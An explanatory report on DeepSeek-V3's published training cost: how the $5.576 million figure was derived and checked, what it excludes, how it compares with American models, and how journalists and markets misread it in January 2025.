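# How markets and politicians reacted to DeepSeek-V3's published training cost

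## What did DeepSeek publish about the cost of training V3?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that produces text after learning from an enormous body of writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 with a paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which put the computation used to train the model at 2.788 million GPU hours and the cost of that computation at $5.576 million. A month later, the dollar figure was central to a record one-day loss in the market value of Nvidia, the American company whose chips DeepSeek had used. It also became part of a dispute over US controls on chip exports and a wider argument about an AI race with China.

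Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, in July 2023 out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer owned the new company and funded its research. The fund had been buying thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021 for its own AI work, so DeepSeek had hardware available when it started. V3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek did not release the training data.

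### The model, the chip and the unit of account

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces of about a word or less. In pre-training, by far the longest stage, V3 learned to predict the next token using 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it briefly on longer inputs, a step the company calls context extension, which raised the amount of text it can process at once from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000. The last stage, post-training, trained the model to act as an assistant. V3 first learned to imitate 1.5 million example answers, then went through reinforcement learning, in which it generated its own answers and a scoring system rewarded the better ones.

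DeepSeek trained V3 on graphics processors, or GPUs, and measured the training in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a day and a hundred running for ten days both come to 24,000 GPU hours. A faster chip does more computation in an hour, so the unit depends on the type of chip. DeepSeek's figures are for the Nvidia H800.

In 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of chips that combine high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that stayed under the limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives the speed of the H800's links inside one machine as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 is also weaker at very high-precision arithmetic, which language models hardly use. It handles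 the arithmetic that training does need about as well as the H100, so DeepSeek's disadvantage was slower data transfer between chips.

That mattered more because V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network processes each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the "experts", and for each token a routing step picks eight of them, alongside one that is always active. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips, but the design greatly reduces the arithmetic needed. Zhao and colleagues give the training computation per token as about 250 billion FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion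 parameters. The other two are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. V3 is the largest of the three by total size but uses the least computation per token, about a tenth of what the Llama model uses.

A low training cost means little if the model performs poorly. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed other open models and did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, V3 scored 88.5, GPT-4o 87.2 and Claude 88.3. V3 scored lower than both on short factual questions in English.

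### The table and its arithmetic

DeepSeek set out the cost in a small table, on the assumption that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| | Pre-training | Context extension | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU hours | 2,664K | 119K | 5K | 2,788K |
| US dollars | $5.328M | $0.238M | $0.01M | $5.576M |

Pre-training accounts for almost 96% of the total. Post-training used 5,000 GPU hours, which would have taken about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

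DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens required 2,664,000 GPU hours, the figure listed for pre-training. On 2,048 chips, that is 1,301 hours, or about 54 days, which fits the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months. If the other two stages also ran on the whole cluster, the full run took just under 57 days.

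The published total of GPU hours exactly equals a rounded rate multiplied by the number of tokens, which suggests that someone calculated it instead of reading it off a log. The rounding makes little difference. In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues published the speed of V3's training as part of a comparison of two ways of wiring the cluster. One training step took 19.9 seconds. At the technical report's batch size of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, a step covers 62.9 million tokens, which makes 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and each trillion takes about 180,200 GPU hours, within about 0.1% of the rounded rate. Both sets of numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that the company's account is consistent, but verifying the account requires an outside check.

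The dollars have a different standing from the hours. The hours are a reported measurement: so many chips ran for so long. The dollars are those hours multiplied by a price that DeepSeek assumed, and the words "assuming the rental price" stand in the table's caption. The company wrote of "our cluster", which suggests that it was not renting the machines at all, and the $5.576 million is then an estimate of what the same hours would have cost a tenant. A different rent gives a different total for the identical run:

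| Assumed rent per H800 hour | Cost of 2.788 million GPU hours |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $4.182 million |
| $2.00 | $5.576 million |
| $3.00 | $8.364 million |

Each ten-cent change in the hourly rent per GPU changes the total by about $279,000. FLOP or GPU hours, adjusted for the type of chip, are therefore better than the dollar total for comparing V3 with another model.

### The sentence after the total

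DeepSeek qualified the $5.576 million figure in the next sentence of the paper's introduction, on the fifth page. It stated that the costs cover only the official training of V3 and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without a component to find out what it contributes. The paper describes several. To test one new training method, for example, DeepSeek trained two versions of a model with about 229 billion parameters, one with the method and one without, on 540 billion tokens each. According to Zhao and colleagues, the engineers tried each technique at length on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and only then combined everything in a single full run. The total in the table is the final-run cost, the cost of the computation for that full run, which produced the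 released model. The paper does not give the total development cost, which would include research, failed runs, staff, data and hardware.

In the running text, the exclusion appears in the sentence right after the dollar total. The table's caption gives the assumed rental price but not the exclusion, so someone who copies only the table will miss it. The abstract and the conclusion both give the 2.788 million GPU hours, without a dollar figure or the exclusion.

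DeepSeek still drew attention to the number. It opens the same paragraph by emphasising "again" how economical the training was, and the abstract describes the hours as what V3 needed for its "full training". In context, "full" means all three stages of the run, but a reader new to the subject could easily take it to mean everything DeepSeek spent.

### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek attributed the low cost to designing the model, the training software and the use of the hardware together. These are the main techniques in its account:

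- A mixture of experts with many small experts keeps the arithmetic per token low.
- A new balancing method keeps the experts about equally busy by adjusting the routing step directly, where older methods relied mainly on a penalty during training that could make the model worse.
- FP8 training does most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles its speed.
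- DualPipe, a scheduling method, lets the chips compute while data are in transit between them.
- Custom communication code moves data between machines with only 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, and a cap on routing sends each token to at most four machines.
- Memory savings, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, spare DeepSeek from splitting single layers across chips, which the H800's slow links make inefficient.
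- Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one, which raised its scores on most tests with the same training data.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the model's working memory of the text so far, and pays off mainly when people use the finished model.

Several items on this list compensate for the H800's limited bandwidth for communicating with other chips. Because V3's experts are spread over many machines, its chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing, but DualPipe runs nearly all of that communication at the same time as the computation.

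FP8 was the riskiest choice on the list because its coarse numbers cause rounding errors that can build up over a long run. DeepSeek's engineers kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision and first tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training. The engineers never had to return to an earlier saved state during the final run, so they didn't have to repeat any of the 54 days of training.

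DeepSeek did not report how many GPU hours it saved with each technique, such as FP8 or DualPipe. But it described the methods in enough detail for other developers to adopt them later.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek became famous for a different model, R1, which it released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers, where it can check its work and try another approach. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, which is V3 before post-training.

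The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model attempts each question 16 times, and simple rules check the results by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against test cases. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better attempts in the group. A first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through this training alone, but its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example answers and further rounds of training. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, V3 solved 39.2% of the problems, R1 solved 79.8%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 79.2%.

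DeepSeek used an internal, unreleased R1 model to generate solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems for V3's post-training, but V3's cost table has no line for that model.

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model. The only training cost it had published for either model was the $5.576 million for V3, from which it trained R1. In September 2025, the supplement to a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* gave a figure for R1 of 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, on 512 chips for about 198 hours. R1 took 41,000, and preparing example data took 5,000. The total excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with an older Nvidia chip, the A100.

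The smaller figure, $294,000 for R1, is also easy to misread because it excludes the cost of training V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this sum came on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. The published runs for V3 and R1 total 2.935 million GPU hours, or $5.87 million at $2 an hour.

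## What does the $5.6 million cover, and is it believable?

The $5.576 million is a believable price for the computation in V3's final training run. Analysts who checked the GPU hours behind it against public facts about the model and the chip found them reasonable. DeepSeek spent far more, very likely hundreds of millions of dollars, before it could train V3, but the evidence for that larger sum is weaker.

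### Checking the GPU hours

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP for each active parameter and each token. Predicting the next token takes two of them, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training, or about 9.6 billion GPU seconds. Dividing the pre-training computation by that time gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU.

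That speed is well below an H800's limit, so the limit does not rule out the reported hours. The utilisation figures that Zhao and colleagues published imply a maximum of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic used for FP8 training. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at about 35% of their 16-bit maximum, or 17% of their 8-bit maximum.

The rule of thumb leaves out part of the attention calculation, in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues include it in their count of 250 billion FLOP per token. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the speed to about 385 trillion FLOP per second, the speed they reported for V3's training.

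Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, reached about the same total in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. It estimated that the chips ran at about 23% of their maximum 8-bit speed, assuming DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800. Epoch AI called the reported hours "if anything high" for a model of this design and was puzzled that the run had cost so much.

It attributed this to communication between chips. Each token's data must be sent to eight experts in each of 58 layers, which adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole run. Sending all of it over the links between machines would take more than 11 days. Returning the results, and repeating the exchange when the parameters are updated, could take longer than the 55 days of training. DeepSeek avoided this delay with techniques such as DualPipe, but much of the chips' capacity still went unused.

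Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a similar calculation on 27 January 2025 using a higher count of 333 billion FLOP per token. Even at that count, 2,048 chips running at full speed would need only about 0.7 million GPU hours, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported. Thompson concluded that the doubters had the burden of proof.

In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, William Press (2025) applied general formulas for a network's computation to V3's published dimensions. He estimated that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. His cost estimate was only $2.9 million because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour.

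The close match in hours is partly luck. Press assumed that most of the training used inputs of 32,000 tokens, which raised his estimate because V3's pre-training used about 4,000. He also lowered it by counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, instead of the two used in the rule of thumb. With both changed, his formula gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.4 million GPU hours at the chip speed he assumed, which is still in the same range as DeepSeek's figure.

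Others doubted the figure because V3 performed so well. By Epoch AI's estimate, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters took about twice as much computation to train as V3 and scored well below it. Epoch AI attributed the difference to progress in methods, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's design improvements, and thought DeepSeek might also have had better data.

All these checks use at least one number that only DeepSeek can confirm. Anyone can download the model and verify its size. Epoch AI calculated from the published configuration that the experts account for 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters (58 layers, 256 experts per layer, and three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers per expert). Outsiders cannot verify the number of training tokens. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made this point in a footnote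 to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, although he took the $6 million at face value.

To hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would have had to understate both the tokens and the hours. If it had trained V3 on twice as many tokens as it reported, in the hours it reported, its chips would have had to run at about 70% of their 16-bit maximum, a doubtful speed for a design that moves so much data. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size.

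### Spending outside the final run

Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out that DeepSeek did not rent the servers and that it also made runs other than V3's final one.

DeepSeek's papers allow a rough estimate of what its ablation experiments cost, which the $5.6 million leaves out. In one comparison, DeepSeek trained two 229-billion-parameter models on 540 billion tokens each. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model of nearly the same size. If the test models needed about as much, the pair took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.5% of the compute used to pre-train V3. That is about $240,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, so 22 comparisons of this size would cost about as much as the final run. DeepSeek did not report how many comparisons it made, and it ran most of its tests on smaller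 models.

DeepSeek also had to pay its staff. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that the company had about 150 employees and had allegedly offered promising candidates salaries of more than $1.3 million. Five such salaries would exceed the cost of the final run. According to the same article, a team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, the compressed working memory used in V3.

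Buying DeepSeek's training cluster would have cost around $50 million, before buildings and electricity. Amodei's essay put the cost of 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800, at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the cluster's 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost of a network for that many chips at $9 million. Renting the cluster at $2 per GPU hour would cost as much as buying it after about 17 months, and V3's final run took less than two months. The run looks cheap partly because the owner can use the same machines for something else afterwards.

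DeepSeek had access to more chips than these, but it is hard to say how many. Patel and colleagues believed that it could use about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They thought the rest were H20s, a weaker version that Nvidia made for China, and that many more H20s were on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, serving users, research and training. Patel and colleagues were confident that the chips had cost more than $500 million. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

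Several well-known people gave the number 50,000, which made it look better supported than it was. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed that Wang had taken this from a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, which referred to "over 50k Hopper GPUs", a category that includes chips less capable than the H100. Amodei also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews. He later corrected himself, citing SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips, and added that nobody could be certain the report was true. All three statements may well go back to SemiAnalysis's estimate.

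Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, write that they designed their training network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs but deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They were describing a single cluster, so DeepSeek may have had other chips elsewhere.

Even if SemiAnalysis was right, neither $500 million nor $1.6 billion is the cost of V3, because the hardware also served other models, DeepSeek's users and High-Flyer's traders, and it kept some of its value after V3 was finished. The total development cost of V3 is between the cost of the final run and the cost of everything the two companies owned, and outsiders cannot narrow that range much. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to quoting one item in a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product, which is a fair criticism of the headline but not of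 DeepSeek's paper.

### Comparing V3 with American models

American companies also spend much more on research, failed runs and chips than on the run that produces a given model, so a fair comparison sets one final run against another. Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared V3's cost with estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field:

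| Model | Estimated cost of training computation | Multiple of V3's $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $79 million | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | $170 million | 30 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | $192 million | 34 |

These multiples exaggerate the gap because the estimates do not use DeepSeek's rent of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Llama's public figure of 30.84 million H100 hours with V3's 2.788 million H800 hours, so Llama used 11 times as many GPU hours. The two chips do the arithmetic used in training at about the same speed. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million. The Stanford estimate of $170 million works out at about $5.50 an hour, so the difference between 11 times and 30 times comes entirely from the hourly price.

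V3 still did at least as well as the Llama model with about a tenth of the chip time. Most of that saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token. That difference would account for nearly the whole gap if Meta and DeepSeek trained on similar amounts of text.

The gap was smaller for a stronger American model. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek tested V3 against, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost about four to seven times as much as V3. Amodei was answering the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That claim compares the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with the American companies' total spending. Patel and colleagues similarly argued that if tens of millions of dollars covered everything Anthropic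 needed, it would not have to raise billions from Google and Amazon.

### Was V3's cost on the normal trend?

Amodei also argued that people in the field should have expected V3's cost to be about this low. Developers regularly find compute multipliers, improvements that give the same result for less computation. With a 2x multiplier, a model that used to cost $10 million to train costs $5 million. Most multipliers are small, but together they steadily lower the cost of any given level of performance. In a 2020 paper, Amodei's team estimated the saving from better algorithms at about 1.68x a year. He guessed that by 2025 the rate was about 4x a year, counting faster progress and better hardware.

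Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote the essay. With training costs falling 4x a year, an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. Amodei judged V3 to be about 2x weaker than Sonnet, so a model of V3's quality would have needed only half of Sonnet's computation even when Sonnet was trained. Half of a quarter is an eighth, so V3 would be on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

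Amodei put Sonnet's cost only at "a few $10M's". V3's $5.576 million fits his trend only if Sonnet cost about eight times as much, or about $45 million. His phrase could mean $45 million, but $30 million fits it at least as well. At $30 million, Sonnet would have cost only 5.4 times as much as V3, so the saving would be smaller than the trend predicts. This is consistent with Amodei's verdict that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

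The result depends heavily on his assumptions. His 8x allows for a full year of progress, yet in the same essay he put V3 level with American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek's own tests also showed V3 about equal to Sonnet, which would remove the factor of two. The table gives the cost of the older model at which V3's $5.576 million would be exactly on a 4x-a-year trend:

| Time between the models | If V3 is 2x weaker | If V3 is equally good |
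|---|---|---|
| 7 months | $25 million | $13 million |
| 10 months | $35 million | $18 million |
| 12 months | $45 million | $22 million |

If the older model cost more than the amount in the table, V3 beat the trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 beat the trend assuming it was equally good, but was close to the trend or somewhat behind it assuming it was 2x weaker. Amodei thought 2x was generous to V3, citing Sonnet's lead in real-world coding and in internal tests, which outsiders cannot inspect. Nothing in the table supports the thirtyfold leap that a comparison with the Stanford estimates suggests.

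Amodei had reasons to want V3 to look unremarkable, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. He was also the source for Sonnet's cost and for the judgement that V3 was 2x weaker. But he accepted DeepSeek's figure, credited the company with "genuine and impressive innovations" and said that V3 deserved more attention than R1. Patel and colleagues, who had no model to sell, also cited estimates that algorithms improve 4x a year, and they expected costs to fall by perhaps another factor of five before the end of 2025.

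The comparison with Llama is harder to fit to the trend. Meta released Llama 3.1 five months before V3. At 4x a year, the expected saving over five months is a factor of 1.8, but V3 saved a factor of 11. This may be partly because Meta was well behind the most efficient American developers. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. Neither of those two companies published its GPU hours, so the public compared V3 with Llama, an inefficient model whose figures were available.

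### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek later reported a cost for R1, which outsiders could compare with their own estimates. Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. It multiplied about 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts per question, 4,000 tokens per attempt and the computation per token. DeepSeek had not published the number of questions or attempts, so Epoch AI borrowed both from an earlier DeepSeek project and warned that this was the weakest part of the estimate. DeepSeek actually used 16 attempts per question, and its reported cost was less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate.

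Patel and colleagues had written that DeepSeek left R1's computation out of the January paper because it would have shown that the company had more GPUs than it had implied. The figure published in September is evidence against that explanation, since it came from a run on 512 chips. However, DeepSeek reported this figure itself, and fewer outside checks exist for it than for V3's.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a training stage that cost about $202,000 at the assumed rent. Amodei had expected large gains of this kind at low cost. In his account, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and several companies could produce a good reasoning model cheaply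 if they already had a strong base model. He expected that period to end as companies raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The $294,000 covers only chip time. It excludes pay for the people who, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, rewrote the model's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the examples that another model then produced from their work. The figure is also a poor comparison for the cost of a whole model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* followed it with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about the stage that DeepSeek had already paid for when it trained V3.

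### Did DeepSeek learn from American models?

The last doubt about the cost concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. If so, DeepSeek saved money by relying on work OpenAI had paid for.

The public evidence from that year is thin. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models. Thompson said nobody outside knew, but "it would be odd if they didn't", because he assumed the practice was widespread. He also thought certain gaps in R1's abilities suggested some distillation from a version of o1. Amodei took no position. The case for simple copying is weaker for R1 because OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but hid its reasoning, which DeepSeek would most have wanted.

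When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. The company acknowledged that the base model, like most language models, was trained on web text, including whatever AI-generated text was already there. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but said that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those replications concern R1's reinforcement learning, so they cannot show what V3 was trained on, and DeepSeek has not published V3's training data.

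Distillation would hardly change the $5.576 million, because training on a token takes the same GPU time whatever its source. Buying another model's outputs would not have cost much either. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output, that much text would cost about $260,000.

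If DeepSeek trained V3 on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, the $5.6 million would be the cost of catching up with existing models. A company without such models to learn from would have to spend more. Thompson argued that with distillation, the leading companies bear the whole cost of advancing the technology while others use the results for free. Distillation would also undermine the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet without using any larger or more expensive model, so part of the gap between the two costs would be money that American companies had already spent.

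## How did a figure published in December become news in late January?

Specialists noticed V3's training cost on the day DeepSeek released the model. Most investors and journalists noticed it a month later, after DeepSeek had released R1 and a free app. By then many were repeating a claim DeepSeek had never made, that a model rivaling OpenAI's best had cost $6 million to develop while American companies were spending billions.

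### From the paper to the market

DeepSeek released V3 and its paper on 26 December 2024. The same day Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted on X that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on "a joke of a budget (2048 GPUs for 2 months, $6M)", as Maginative reported. He added that models this capable were supposed to need closer to 16,000 GPUs. His rounded numbers were right, and his wording made clear that the money covered two months of running the chips. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a post in Interconnects, a newsletter for people who follow AI research, reprinted DeepSeek's cost table with advice on how to interpret it.

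Few people outside this circle took an interest. Patel and colleagues wrote that they had been discussing DeepSeek for months while the broader American public did not care.

DeepSeek launched its app on 10 January and released R1 on 20 January. On 21 January President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on data centres for AI. That was about 90,000 times the published cost of V3's final training run. But Stargate was meant to serve many models and their users for years, so V3's cost couldn't show whether the plan was too large.

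Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst in Brooklyn, did the most to explain DeepSeek to investors. According to MarketWatch's *Blogger who helped spark Nvidia's $600 billion stock collapse* (2025), he started writing on the afternoon of Friday 24 January and by early Saturday had nearly 12,000 words, which he published on his blog as *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*. (To short a share is to bet that its price will fall.) DeepSeek was only part of his case. He also argued that Nvidia's biggest customers were designing their own chips, that competing hardware and software were eroding its lead, and that developers might run out of good training data. More efficient models gave those customers another reason to buy less. Few professionals were making this argument. A week later, MarketWatch found that 61 of 67 analysts rated Nvidia a buy and none rated it a sell.

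On Saturday morning 35 people were reading the post. By that night 1,500 were reading it at once, and San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, had the most readers of any city. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had shared it with his 1.8 million followers on X, and the investor Naval Ravikant with his 2.6 million. Morgan Brown, a vice president at Dropbox, pointed to it in a thread that drew more than 13 million views.

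Emanuel distinguished between DeepSeek's two models and gave just over $5 million as the complete cost of training V3, compared with more than $100 million for a single American model. He also repeated an estimate, already circulating online, that DeepSeek trained about 45 times more efficiently than its leading competitors. Willison (2025) passed this estimate on to software developers on 27 January in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. The estimate looks too high. If it were right, an equivalent American training run would cost about $250 million, more than the Stanford AI Index estimated for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 or Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In GPU hours, V3 was only 11 times more efficient than Llama 3.1.

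*Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is threatening Nvidia's AI dominance* (Nolan, 2025) reported on the morning of Monday 27 January that interest in R1 itself had jumped over the same weekend. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", and DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's US App Store. Meta had reportedly set up four "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had cut its training costs. Nvidia's shares fell about 12.5% when the US market opened that Monday, and the company ended the day with a record one-day loss.

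### How the claim changed

The cost DeepSeek claimed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* covered only the final training run. Journalists widened the claim within a few days in late January. A CNBC report of 24 January, republished as Newsio's *How China's new AI model DeepSeek is threatening U.S. dominance* (2025), still attributed the cost to V3, but the Washington Examiner's *Chinese AI company DeepSeek has US spooked as powerful new competitor* (2025), published on 27 January, and Fortune (2025), a day later, did not.

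| Date and outlet | Published wording | What DeepSeek had reported |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January, Newsio | The December model took "less than $6 million to build" | $5.576 million for the official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments |
| 27 January, Washington Examiner | DeepSeek "developed the model with around $6 million" and released it on 20 January | A cost for V3, released in December; no cost for R1 |
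| 28 January, Fortune | R1's "alleged $6 million budget" was "peanuts compared with the billions" in Silicon Valley | The assumed rent of the chips for one run |

None of these sentences mentioned the exclusion. Once "training" became "building" or "developing", readers had no reason to suspect that the figure left anything out. It then seemed natural to compare the $6 million with an American company's total spending. The Washington Examiner, for example, followed its figure by saying that OpenAI had spent billions developing ChatGPT in 2024.

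The confusion of V3 with R1 is understandable because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and gave no separate cost for R1, so V3's was the only figure available. The timing of the papers probably added to the confusion. The cost appeared in the V3 paper, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) dates to 27 December. It dates the R1 paper to 22 January, the week of R1's release. NBC News' *China heralds DeepSeek as a symbol of AI advancements amid U.S. restrictions* apparently placed the cost report in that same week, when DeepSeek "published a technical report" that unnerved investors.

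Naming the wrong model was the least important error. R1's own training added only about 5% to V3's cost, according to the figure DeepSeek published later, so "about $6 million" happened to be nearly right. Changing "train" to "develop" was a much bigger error, because DeepSeek had very likely spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it could train V3. The comparison with "billions" was even more misleading, since $2 billion alone is about 360 times the cost of V3's final training run.

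Nolan cited a second number, writing that DeepSeek had developed R1, "by some estimates", at 3% to 5% of the cost of OpenAI's o1. Neither company had published what its reasoning model cost to train, but both had published what they charged customers to use it. Taboga lists R1's prices as $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1-preview. R1's prices were therefore about 3.7% of o1-preview's for both input and output. The estimate may well have started as a comparison of prices like these, which somebody then mistook for a comparison of development costs.

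Some writers were more careful. Scott Nover, writing for GZERO Media in late January, attributed the $6 million to R1 but described it as the cost of computing power. He also cited a New York Times comparison in which Meta had spent ten times as much on its model, which is close to the ratio in GPU hours. The University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025) gave an accurate short account on 29 January, two days after the sell-off. It attributed the $5.58 million to training V3, compared it with the training of GPT-4, and discussed R1 separately.

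### Who was paying attention, and when

Electronic Specifier's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google trends* reported that the worldwide Google Trends score for DeepSeek rose fiftyfold in the week ending 27 January. The score is relative, with 100 marking the busiest point in the chosen period, so it rose from about 2 to 100 but doesn't measure how many people were searching. Search interest was highest in China, but DeepSeek also passed ChatGPT in the United States. Google later ranked DeepSeek sixth among the trending searches of 2025 worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal.

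*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) examined who reacted to DeepSeek on the social network. It identified 17 groups of users from "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. Six groups were connected with AI, such as researchers, activists and artists, and 11 were academic disciplines. The study mapped who followed whom in each group and collected every post from 1 January to 1 March 2025 that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek". It counted a user as engaged for 24 hours after such a post.

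The researchers then borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. In their version, a user can start posting about DeepSeek for two reasons: because accounts the user follows are posting about it, or because of something outside the network, such as a news report. To measure the outside influence, they looked at users who followed nobody already engaged, and compared how often these users began posting on 27 January with the rate in a quiet period. They summarised the spread inside each group in one number:

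R₀ = (β / γ) × λ

Here β is the rate at which engagement spreads along each follow link, γ is the rate at which users stop engaging, and λ measures how strongly the group's pattern of links can amplify a topic. A discussion can grow by itself if R₀ is above 1, but if R₀ is below 1, it dies out unless outside news sustains it.

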